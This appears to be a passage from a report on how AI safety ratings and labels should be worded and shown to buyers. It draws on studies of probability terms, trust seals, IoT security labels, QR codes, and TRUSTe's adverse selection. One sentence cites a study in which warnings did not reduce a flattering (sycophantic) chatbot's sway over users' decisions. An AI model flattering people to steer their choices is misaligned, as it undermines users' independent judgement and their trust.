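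Budescu and colleagues repeated the work with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). They compared people who could look up the definitions in a table with people who saw the numbers in the sentence itself. The second group's interpretations were closer to what the panel meant, and the pattern was much the same in every language. An evaluator who defines "low risk" in a glossary should therefore expect many readers to miss the definition.

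If people read AI ratings the same way, "very unlikely to give harmful answers" will sound worse than the evaluator meant and "likely to give harmful answers" will sound better, so ratings given only in words would make good and bad systems look more alike. Words are also too coarse for chatbot failure rates. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply to failure rates of both 0.9% and 0.01%, a 90-fold difference.

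The number needs a base as well. "Four in 1,000" could refer to provocative test prompts, ordinary conversations or users.

### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Some adjectives imply things that a test can't support. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, examined two common ones. They randomly assigned 478 online participants to read a definition, attributed to experts, of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then read three short stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The two groups' stories differed only in which adjective they used. Participants rated how far the AI was to blame and how confident they would be in using it, then answered eight questions about the technology in general.

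Calling the AI "trustworthy" made no significant difference to blame, confidence, belief in the AI's competence or intention to use it. But people who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that learning to use it would be easy, and that such technologies "care about our well-being". The second effect matters for ratings because passing a safety test doesn't mean that software cares about anyone.

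The finding about ease of use is weak. The study compared the groups on 13 measures, and with that many independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" difference about half the time. The result for ease of use only just passed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.048), while the one for caring (*p* = 0.003) would remain significant after a standard correction for 13 tests (author's calculations). But as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge, their definition of trustworthy AI required the AI to care about ethical norms, so the definition, rather than the word, may have caused the effect.

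The experiment also had no group that saw neither word, so it can't show whether "reliable" inflates people's opinions too. It gives evaluators a modest reason to drop "trustworthy", since participants who saw that word were no more willing to use the AI than those who saw "reliable". "Reliable" isn't a good substitute in a legend, because it is also a general verdict on the product. "Gave 4 harmful answers in 1,000 tests" better describes what the evaluator knows.

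### Short marks with details behind a link

This information won't all fit on a small mark. Designers of security labels for internet-connected devices often use a layered label, which puts a short mark on the product and the details on a web page.

Singapore has run a cybersecurity labelling scheme since 2020. About 870 products had earned its label by mid-February 2026, according to Berita Harian's *S’pura perketat keselamatan siber ‘router’ kediaman jelang akhir 2027*. The label shows a registration number and one of four levels, marked in asterisks, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers*. Shoppers can check whether a product is on the agency's public list.

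Each level of asterisks combines stricter requirements with stronger evidence. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) bases Levels 1 and 2 solely on the manufacturer's declaration. A laboratory and the agency review the paperwork, but nobody has to test the device independently. At Level 3 a laboratory scans the software for known flaws, and at Level 4 it also tries to break into the device. A shopper comparing a camera with two asterisks to one with three would probably not guess that independent testing begins at three asterisks.

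Other limits appear only on the agency's website. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme* says that hackers can still break into a labelled device, and that a label lasts only as long as the manufacturer provides security updates, up to three years. "Security updates until June 2028" would fit on a box and help a shopper more than a registration number does.

A web page, unlike a printed box, can be updated when a labelling scheme changes. Singapore is still expanding its scheme. Home routers on sale there must meet Level 1, and Young (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the government intends to raise the minimum to the equivalent of Level 2 by 2027. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, mutual recognition with Finland ended in August 2025, when Finland was closing its own scheme, and an arrangement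 with Japan began in June 2026.

The American equivalent, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, is not yet in shops. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) created a voluntary mark with a QR code that links to a public registry. The first lead administrator, the testing company UL, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman was concerned about UL's ties to China. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named a replacement the following April. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the FCC now aims to have labels on products in 2027, although it hasn't settled the security requirements or test methods.

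In October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on the label's design and on a plan to make manufacturers renew their certification every three years. Comments are due by 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. The proposed label would show whether the manufacturer keeps a "bill of materials", an inventory of the product's hardware and software parts, but shoppers would have to scan the QR code to learn how long the manufacturer promises security support. Few shoppers will know what to do with the first fact, and most would benefit from knowing when updates stop, so the FCC would do better to put the support period on the label and move the bill of materials entry behind the QR code.

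The FCC has also asked what should happen when a product's permission to use the mark expires or an administrator revokes it. Changing the registry is easy, but boxes already in a warehouse will keep their marks. AI ratings can avoid this problem because most buyers use a chatbot on a screen. If the evaluator hosts the image of the grade, it can replace an expired grade with the word "expired" everywhere at once.

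A chatbot's grade should seemingly last six months at most, and less if the model changes. Between July and early December 2026, evaluators went from testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so three years would be far too long.

### How many people open the details

Few shoppers look up the information behind a label. *Consumers want food labelling details spoon-fed* (2019) describes a field experiment with 417 people at a ferry terminal in Delaware, in which researchers offered information about specially bred oysters in several ways before participants decided whether to buy any. Of those given a clickable link, 20% opened it, but only 1% of those given a QR code scanned it with their own phone. When the researchers supplied a scanner, more than half used it. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% represents about one person, so the figure is imprecise, but the gap between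 using a phone and using a supplied scanner is too large to be chance.

A much larger experiment produced a similar figure for information one click away. The European Commission's *Evaluating consumers’ willingness and ability to use digital food information* had 3,420 people in Spain, Germany and Bulgaria choose between pairs of food products online. Some products had all their information on the label, while others had part of it behind a QR code that participants could click to open. Participants opened the codes 24% of the time. About 37% of participants never opened one, and only 4% opened them all. Participants also knew less about the products with codes, yet chose them just as often. A developer might therefore lose no customers by moving unwelcome details behind a link.

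Surveys make the codes look more popular. In Wynne-Jones's article *Three Quarters Of Consumers Have Scanned A QR Code*, 75% of respondents in five European countries said they had scanned one on food or drink. But that 75% includes people who had done so only once in five years, and a trade body for spirits producers sponsored the survey. The experiments are better evidence because they show what people did.

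None of these figures comes from safety ratings, and people may look more closely at a security camera than at an oyster. *Ask the Experts* (2020), a study of layered privacy and security labels, doesn't settle whether they do. Researchers showed 15 consumers mock boxes for two security cameras but opened the details page for them, so we can't tell how many would have opened it themselves.

A link beside an on-screen rating is easier to open than a QR code because it takes one tap and no camera. In *AI scoring beyond technical performance*, the designers Keeley and Noothout suggest showing grades in the menus where people choose a model, with each grade linked to a shared database. Even so, if one person in four opens the link, the rest will decide without it. An evaluator should therefore put anything that could reverse a buyer's decision beside the grade, including the most important untested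 hazard and the expiry date. Prompts, methods and detailed results can go behind the link. It should lead to the evaluator's own page, because a developer would be tempted to use it for marketing, which is how companies mainly use QR codes on food packaging, according to BakeryandSnacks' *QR codes on-pack* (2026).

### Quoting a grade in advertising

Many buyers will first see a grade in the developer's advertising, without the legend. MLCommons tries to keep part of the legend with the grade. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a developer to link to an official result or state the system's overall grade. A developer that states the grade must also name the system, the language, the benchmark and the benchmark's version, and give the date it retrieved the result from the MLCommons website.

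The other rules are meant to stop developers from misleading people with true results. Developers may not publish results from practice tests. They may compare official results only if the benchmark, version and language match. If they combine results from several AILuminate benchmarks, they must cite each one, explain the method and not present the combined result as official. They also may not suggest that MLCommons endorses the product.

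These rules are stricter than a ban on false statements, but they leave two gaps. The retrieval date shows when the developer looked up the grade, which could be years after the test. An advert could give an old result a recent date and still follow the rules, as long as the result was still on the website. MLCommons should require the test date as well.

The developer also doesn't have to explain the grade. An advert can announce a "Very Good" without mentioning that the grade compares the system with a reference system, or that the test covered only single replies. The guidelines let developers state only the overall grade, which sensibly stops them from advertising just the hazard on which their system scored best. But it also means they don't have to mention the one on which it scored worst. A short sentence from the evaluator that developers had to quote in full would fix both problems.

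### A specimen legend

Brindle is a fictional chatbot for schools. An evaluator held 1,000 test conversations with it in each of three areas, and it gave four harmful answers about self-harm, three about violence and two about sexual content. The table's second column gives a poor legend for this result, and the third gives a corrected one.

| Item | Poor legend | Corrected legend | Reason for the change |
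|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Brindle | Brindle for Schools 4.2, pupil account, default settings | The developer also sells a version for adults, with weaker filters. |
| Grade | Safety grade: B | Grade B, second of five: few failures found | Readers can't judge a B without knowing the scale. |
| Result | Very unlikely to give harmful answers | At most 4 harmful answers per 1,000 test conversations in any area. We tried to provoke them, so the rate in ordinary use will differ. | People disagree about what "very unlikely" means, and a number needs a base. |
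| Meaning of the grade | None | B means fewer than 10 per 1,000 in every area, after allowing for chance. | Buyers can decide whether the boundary is strict enough for them. |
| Scope | Covers all major risks | We tested English text chats about self-harm, violence and sexual content. | Nobody can test all major risks. |
| Gaps | None | We did not test voice, images or privacy. | Schools would probably assume that the grade covers these. |
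| Evidence | Rigorously tested by experts | How thoroughly checked: limited (1 of 4) | The evaluator had only a few weeks and little internal information. |
| Date | 2026 | Test dates: 5 to 23 October 2026 | Brindle had three different models in 2026. |
| Expiry | None | Expires 30 April 2027, or sooner if the model changes. Current status: (link) | A new model could make the grade false. |
| Funding | Independent | The developer paid for the test but could not change or block the result. | Readers can judge the conflict of interest themselves. |
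| Closing line | A trustworthy companion for every pupil | Removed | This is advertising, and no test could support it. |

Brindle only just earned its B. With four failures in 1,000 conversations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such tests is below about 9.2 per 1,000. A fifth failure in the same area would have raised that limit to about 10.5, and Brindle would have missed the grade (author's calculations). The details page should give the results for all three areas, so that a school worried about self-harm can see that Brindle did worst in that area.

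The corrected legend fits on a download page but is too long for a menu or an advert. For those, the evaluator could write a one-sentence version and forbid the developer to shorten it: "Grade B for English text chats on pupil accounts in Brindle for Schools 4.2; limited check, October 2026; voice, images and privacy not tested; expires April 2027 or when the model changes."

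## How buyers interpret grades

A parent could read the whole legend for Brindle, the fictional school chatbot, and still misunderstand its B grade. She might think the B means that Brindle gets its facts right, or assume that an ungraded rival is about as safe. Evaluators can only find out how common such mistakes are by testing ratings on readers.

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment testing how people interpret a graded AI safety rating, such as a C+ or a "Very Good". The closest studies used seals for AI systems and security labels for household devices. Most measured trust or buying intentions, which are easier to measure than understanding.

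### What a seal does to trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), an early study, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal, and rated both uses again as if the systems had earned it.

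With the seal, average trust in systems for high-stakes uses rose from 49 to 58, and willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61. For low-stakes uses, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. People still trusted a high-stakes system with the seal less than a low-stakes system without it, so the seal didn't override their sense of the risk. But everyone rated the same systems twice, with an explanation of the seal in between, and some may have raised their scores because they guessed the researchers expected higher ones.

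Later experiments avoid this problem. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues showed a label for "trustworthy AI" to some participants and not to others. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, mostly about a fictional system called MyJob that decides which job applicants get an interview. In the largest, with a mainly British sample, people rated a system's competence at 5.1 out of 7 with the label and 4.3 without it, and their intention to use it was 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without. The label had about the same effect for a music recommender as for MyJob, although the Swiss survey had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

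The second experiment compared a simple seal with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised belief in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points, although the list contained no test results. An evaluator could therefore make a rating more persuasive by adding impressive headings, without giving buyers more evidence.

By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. De Almeida's team told participants that a specialist foundation and a panel of experts had checked the system, which may have made the issuer seem trustworthy. In the Swiss survey, 49% of answers named the government as the right body to award a label, 37% named a non-governmental organisation and 5% named a company.

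The effect may also fade with use. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of an online study, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but this effect faded once they had used the system. Chatbot buyers may take longer to adjust their trust. A school could use a chatbot for a year without seeing a dangerous answer about self-harm, because such answers are rare and pupils may not report them.

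A useful rating should raise trust in safe systems and lower it in unsafe ones, so higher trust is a poor measure of a rating's success. MyJob doesn't exist, so nobody can say whether it deserved a 5.1. Researchers could offer people two chatbots with known failure rates and check whether more of them choose the safer one when they see the grades. They should also record what people do, since opinions can change while behaviour stays much the same. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), for example, explicit warnings made people think less of a flattering chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

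### What people will give up for a label

People can tell a researcher that they would trust a labelled product without putting any money at stake. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) therefore had 610 people bid for a label with money they had earned in an online game. Players chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised using their personal data (50 coins were worth a dollar). If the data leaked, a seller's algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more.

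Players then bid for a label that would remove the risk of a leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because players could avoid the risk for that price by taking the standard basket. Players who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Some players knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, which made their expected loss 9 coins. Those among them who had used the AI system still bid 17.3 on average.

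Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for certainty about privacy, but the design leaves room for doubt. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so a confused player who chose the middle of the range would have bid 15. Players also bid about as much when the extra charge came from a lottery unrelated to privacy. And the label removed the risk completely, which no AI safety rating can do, so a buyer who mistook a top grade for such a guarantee would pay too much.

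In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured how much an independent audit matters when people can also see other facts about a system. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two invented hiring systems. They varied the systems' features randomly and independently, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

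| Feature | Effect on the chance of choosing the system |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 percentage points |
| A human makes the decision, with help from AI | +27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation of the decision | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

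The audit had the smallest effect. Participants saw only whether an audit was "available", not its results, but they still preferred systems that had one. A developer could therefore gain customers by advertising an audit without disclosing that the result was bad. The difference in error rates had about four times the effect of the audit, which suggests that people will use a plain number when they get one.

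The people making these hypothetical choices were those the system would judge. A company buying hiring software might care less about rejected applicants' right to a human review. The audit also looked for bias between groups, and applicants might have given more weight to an audit of something that worried them more.

### Seals, grades and written information

The closest comparison of label formats comes from research on connected devices, such as security cameras and smart televisions. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) tested a seal, graded labels and labels with written information. Participants chose between devices that differed in label, functions and price. They were significantly more likely to pick a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security.

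That exception supports using grades, because it suggests that people noticed a bad one. A seal can't warn people this way, because weak devices don't carry one. But if a weak grade attracts no customers, manufacturers have no reason to display it, so a voluntary grading scheme may look much like a seal in practice.

People also valued the labels highly. Johnson and colleagues report that, for two of the labels, participants would pay as much for security as for premium functions. Participants' written answers suggested that the labels had not given them a false sense of security, but this is weak evidence, because someone with a false sense of security wouldn't know it.

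Buyers can be wrong about which format will help them. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 500 people use four label designs to compare light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. At first, participants thought the labels with the most information would help them most. After comparing products, they moved towards designs that took less effort to read. An evaluator who asks parents what they want on a label will therefore probably include too much, and would learn more by watching them choose between two apps.

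All of this evidence comes from research settings, where people may pay more attention to a label than they would in a shop. The Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA (2025), concluded from its study that security labels could improve people's choices of smart devices. It suggested working with a retailer to see how labels affect real purchases.

### Extending a grade to qualities nobody tested

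People sometimes treat a label as praise for the whole product. In the first MyJob experiment, the seal raised people's belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points. It also raised their belief in its goodwill and integrity by 0.84 points, on a scale with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", although nothing on the simple seal was about caring. The name "trustworthy AI" may partly explain this, since Dorsch and Deroy found a similar effect when they described AI as "trustworthy".

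Technical terms cause a different version of the mistake. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom had built AI systems or used them at work. They showed each person labels for two image-recognition models, in the style of the EU energy label. One line gave the model's "robustness", meaning how well it handled images altered to fool it. An engineer at an IT company thought it meant "that the model hallucinates very little", but hallucination is a chatbot fault that the robustness rating didn't measure.

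The researchers counted 18 comments that showed confusion about robustness and 15 that showed confusion about accuracy. A few talkative participants could account for many of these comments. The participants had volunteered because the subject interested them, so ordinary buyers would probably be more confused.

Everyday words can mislead people too. The Swiss label covers security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the label. Its definition of security covered what 11 of them had in mind, but its definition of fair user interaction did so for only two. Some also noticed that the label did not cover how often an AI system gives correct answers, and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". The interviews lasted up to 90 minutes and the interviewer asked people to look for drawbacks, so a parent on an app's download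 page is less likely to notice what is missing.

The best remedy is to name each grade after the behaviour tested. A parent can read everything she worries about into "Safety: B", but less into "Harmful answers to teenagers: B". "Resists altered images" would have been clearer than "robustness". None of these studies tested such wording, but an evaluator could check it when showing buyers a draft of the legend.

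### Reading a relative grade as an absolute one

A reader who doesn't know that AILuminate's "Good" is a comparison with a reference system will probably take the word at face value.

The labels in the study by Fischer and colleagues also used colours from green to red to grade each model relative to others. Fourteen comments showed confusion about this, including a cloud engineer's question, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Several people did not notice the icons' colours until they saw the second label. A relative grade is hard to interpret for a buyer who looks at only one chatbot and has no other grades to compare it with.

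These comments show that people were puzzled, but not that they drew the wrong conclusion. Krishan did draw the wrong conclusion, by treating Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index as a verdict on its safety. A researcher could test how common this mistake is by showing one group the word "Good" and another "Good: about as many harmful answers as a typical small model". Both groups would then estimate how many harmful answers the system gives in 1,000 tests. If the first group gave much lower estimates, the word alone would be misleading them.

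An evaluator that grades systems relative to one another can use grade names that state the comparison, such as "Better than most" or "About average". Buyers are unlikely to mistake "About average" for a promise of safety. The job seekers' choices also suggest that buyers would consider a measured failure rate printed beside the grade.

### Treating adjacent grades as far apart

The best evidence that people react to the step between two grades comes from restaurants. The review site Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so averages of 3.74 and 3.76 appear as 3.5 and 4 stars. *Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) used this rounding to compare restaurants with nearly identical averages. An extra half star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often, and the effect was larger when diners had less information from other sources.

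Buyers of AI usually have very little information besides a grade, so they might rely heavily on a difference in grades even when the underlying scores are close. EuroSafeAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A and Claude Opus 4.6 a B, but their scores were only two points apart. If each score had a standard error of two points, the chance that Opus was actually better would be about one in four (author's calculation, assuming independent, normally distributed errors and no earlier evidence about either model).

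An evaluator can make the jump between grades less abrupt by showing each system's score on a continuous bar, with the letter grades marked along it and a band for the range of error. A buyer would see at once that the bands for Sonnet and Opus overlap. If a menu has no room for a bar, the evaluator could write "B, close to A" instead.

But a range of error may deter some buyers. In Erlei and colleagues' game, some players knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. About half of the players who knew the exact figure used the AI system, whether the extra charge depended on a data leak or a lottery. Of those who knew only the range, 56% used it when the charge depended on a lottery, but only 34% did when it depended on a leak of their age, gender and income. Players seem to have tolerated a vague risk of losing money better than a vague risk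 to their privacy.

An evaluator who gives a product's grade as a range could make it look riskier than a rival product with a single, falsely precise grade. Evaluators can avoid this by agreeing to print ranges for every product. Buyers would then compare ranges with ranges, and developers would have no reason to prefer an evaluator who hides the uncertainty.

### Failing to suspect an unrated product

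In theory, voluntary ratings should reveal every chatbot's grade. If five chatbots have true grades from 1 to 5 (best), and buyers assume that an unrated chatbot is an average 3, the developers of the 4 and the 5 will publish their grades. Careful buyers then realise that the remaining three average 2, so the developer of the 3 publishes too. The same reasoning leads the developer of the 2 to publish, and buyers can conclude that the remaining chatbot is a 1.

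The argument fails if buyers don't reason this way. If they keep assuming that an unrated chatbot is a 3, the developers of the chatbots graded 1 and 2 do best to withhold their grades. Those two chatbots average 1.5, half the grade buyers assume.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but the guessers still guessed too high when the number was hidden. Their guesses came down only after repeated feedback, which buyers of AI rarely get.

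In a later game by the same researchers, forcing everyone to disclose didn't solve the problem. Players had to report their number truthfully but could make the report as complicated as they liked. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and the guessers made systematic mistakes reading them. A regulator who requires developers to publish safety results should therefore also prescribe the format.

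The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues tested how people judge an AI system without a label. Everyone read that a second system had "not received a certification label". People who had seen a label on the first system rated the second one's competence at 3.9 out of 7, while people who had seen no label rated it 4.2, slightly above the middle of the scale. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.0 compared with 3.3. A label on one product can therefore make people warier of another that lacks one, but the drop in perceived competence was less than half the gain from having a label.

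Buyers may be right not to assume the worst about an unrated product. In the laboratory game, silence was always a choice, but a chatbot can lack a rating because no evaluator has tested it yet or because its developer can't afford the test. Treating every unrated product as dangerous would penalize small companies for their size. Scharowski and colleagues point out that buyers can't tell from a missing seal whether a product failed an audit or never had one.

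When a list shows grades for other chatbots, evaluators and app stores could label an unrated one "No rating: developer declined" or "No rating: not yet tested". Buyers could then tell which developers had declined a test. The evaluator should choose the label, because a developer that declined would probably say it was still waiting to be tested.

### What professional buyers use

A procurement team has more time than a parent and can ask the supplier questions. Much less is known about how such teams use safety grades, because researchers don't seem to have observed any of them doing so. The evidence consists of what rating providers think companies want and what technical staff say they would do.

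RiskRubric rates AI models for corporate security teams. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) presents it as a solution for engineers who wait for approval and managers who guess at risks. It covered more than 40 models at launch. Each model gets a letter grade from A to F and separate ratings for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Customers can download a one-page report card for their risk register, the list a company keeps of known hazards. Sima also promised detailed test logs within months.

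If Sima is right about the market, security teams want a grade that gives the engineers a quick answer and a report they can show an auditor later. But Sima was advertising the scheme, and chairs the AI safety initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that published the announcement. The announcement is no evidence that customers read the test logs or base their decisions on the grade.

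The small number of test prompts also limits what buyers can conclude from a grade. The announcement mentions just over 200 adversarial prompts per model, so a model that passed them all could still have a failure rate of about 1.5% (author's calculation). A test of this size is enough to drop a very weak model from a shortlist, but not to approve a customer service chatbot that thousands of people will try to trick.

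The 16 people whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed described a similar division of labour. One developer called the label "perfect" for a first look at which model to start with. Another said he would still have to read the research paper. The head of an AI start-up preferred to test models himself and thought the label would be most valuable in presentations to customers. So the label may help technical buyers make a shortlist and help suppliers close a sale. Most of the interviewees were developers, and they were predicting their own behaviour, so their answers are only a rough guide to what a procurement department does.

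The interviews also suggest that a label can influence what professionals ask about. When participants described what they needed from AI in general, they talked mostly about whether it worked well. After they saw labels that included energy use, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. A rating that covers cheating but not privacy might lead a company to question its suppliers about cheating and forget about privacy. Evaluators should therefore list the untested areas in the same place and type size as the tested ones.

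Some professional buyers aren't experts. *Trust in data processing*, by the German research institute WIK, identified 49 seals and certificates that might matter to small and medium-sized companies. Such a company often has to do its own research to tell whether a seal meets its needs. A dental practice that wants a chatbot to book appointments is about as unlikely as a parent to understand a test log, so it needs the short version of a rating too.

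Larger companies can make the opposite mistake from the guessers in the laboratory game by ruling out every unrated product. A tender that accepts only products with a B or better excludes safe ones from developers that no evaluator has tested. A better tender would set a maximum failure rate for the few behaviours that matter most to the company, and let an unrated supplier commission a test on the same terms. To support such a tender, the evaluator has to publish the results for each behaviour in a file that the company can sort and filter, along with the number of prompts and the range of error.

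Evaluators could easily learn more about how companies use ratings. They host the grade and the full report, so they can count how many business customers open the report and see which pages they read. They could also ask procurement teams for the documents from ten recent purchases. If most files contained only the letter grade, evaluators would know that even professional buyers need the main warnings printed beside it.

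## Endorsing a system or stating its shortfall

An evaluator has to decide whether a rating should recommend products that pass a test, as a seal does, or draw attention to defects, as a warning label does. A graded rating can do some of both if every grade below the top comes with a shortfall statement explaining what kept the product from a higher grade. The choice affects what buyers learn, which companies take part and what those companies fix.

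### The case for a seal

ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran an article proposing voluntary AI ratings modelled on American film ratings. In the 1960s, vague local rules about what theatres could show made it risky to distribute a film nationwide. The industry responded with a single set of ratings that let viewers and parents decide for themselves. AI developers now face a similar patchwork of state laws. According to the article, these laws could favour large companies with legal departments and keep out start-ups.

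Under the proposal, developers could submit their models to an independent evaluator and earn labels such as "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" or "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts". Developers who earned labels would gain customers and reduce their risk of liability. State attorneys general could pursue companies that misrepresented a rating. A council of developers, regulators, consumer advocates and academics, serving staggered terms, would run the scheme to stop a few big companies from controlling it.

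The proposal's main attraction is that a busy parent can understand "child-safe" at a glance. But "child-safe" is a stronger claim than a film rating and has weaker evidence behind it. An R indicates what kind of film to expect without approving or condemning it, whereas "child-safe" is an approval. Raters can also watch a whole film, which is the same for every audience, but nobody can read every conversation a chatbot might have. A label closer to the film model would describe the product, for example "discusses sex and violence; remembers earlier chats".

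Developers can already imply approval through a product's name. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) warned that the teen mode could give parents "false confidence" in safeguards that often fail. An independent seal would at least require someone other than OpenAI to check those safeguards.

### Why untrustworthy websites wanted a seal of trust

Websites used seals to win customers' trust long before chatbots did. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined the best-known seal, which TRUSTe issued to certify sites' privacy practices. He checked the safety of about half a million of the most popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites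 offered and scanned them for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. A single sign-up at one certified site, which promised "free" gifts, led to 485 emails a week. Complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test, but sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

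This is an example of adverse selection. Any site might win customers with a seal, but a dubious one often has more to gain because it lacks a good reputation. If both can get the seal equally easily, dubious sites will be more likely to apply. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show when a seal is good news:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Trustworthy sites must be more likely to carry the seal than untrustworthy ones. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had it. TRUSTe would have had to turn away 28 of its 50 untrustworthy members to bring its share of untrustworthy sites down to the average for sites without the seal (author's calculations).

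TRUSTe was not set up to reject many applicants. It relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, so every rejection cost TRUSTe money.

Edelman suggests that the public may keep trusting such a seal, and companies may keep paying for it, because people learn slowly and the good reputation of the first members benefits those who join later. None of the 28 sites that had the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, judging by their later behaviour. By January 2006, 3.4% of the 1,554 members, which included less popular sites, were untrustworthy.

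TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both statements could be true without refuting the study. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy, and a site could follow them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Visitors who saw the seal probably took it as a sign of good business practice in general. A "child-safe" seal for AI would have the same problem if it meant only that a chatbot refuses sexual roleplay.

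A stricter seal did better. BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to join a local branch, have a satisfactory complaint record and comply with about three dozen privacy rules. Only three of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. This result shows no sign of adverse selection, but it doesn't prove that the seal identified more trustworthy sites, because a random group of sites would do at least that well about 7% of the time (author's calculation). But the detailed checks were slow. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

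Strict standards work only if the evaluator tests the behaviour that buyers care about and can afford to reject companies that pay it. Publishing the name of every applicant that fails would also help, because it would give developers that expect to fail a reason not to apply. The film-style proposal includes public criteria and penalties for false claims, but neither would stop a developer from truthfully advertising that it had passed an easy test.

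### What warning labels changed in Chile

If the law requires every company to use a warning label, the label doesn't depend on which companies choose to apply for one. Since June 2016, packaged food in Chile has had to carry a label such as "High in sugar" if it exceeds a legal limit for added sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. One product can have up to four labels.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies*, followed regular customers of Walmart, the country's largest food retailer. After the labels appeared, the sugar in each dollar's worth of food fell from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, or 9%, and calories fell by 6%. Some shoppers switched products, and some companies changed their recipes. The labels may not account for all of these declines, because they appeared nationwide, which left no comparison group, and the same law banned labelled products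 from schools and restricted advertising to children.

The labels had the most effect when they surprised people. Sales of labelled breakfast cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, but those of labelled soft drinks fell by only 10%. In a survey of 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels then, people's estimates of the sugar in each soft drink correlated closely with the true amounts (0.94), but their estimates of the calories in each cereal correlated only weakly (0.23). Shoppers already knew that ordinary cola is sugary, but many had apparently thought some sugary cereals were healthy.

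If the same holds for AI, the warning "This chatbot can make mistakes" will change few purchases, because most buyers already know this. "Parents may not receive an alert if their child mentions suicide" is more likely to change purchases, because parents who set up the alerts expect them to work.

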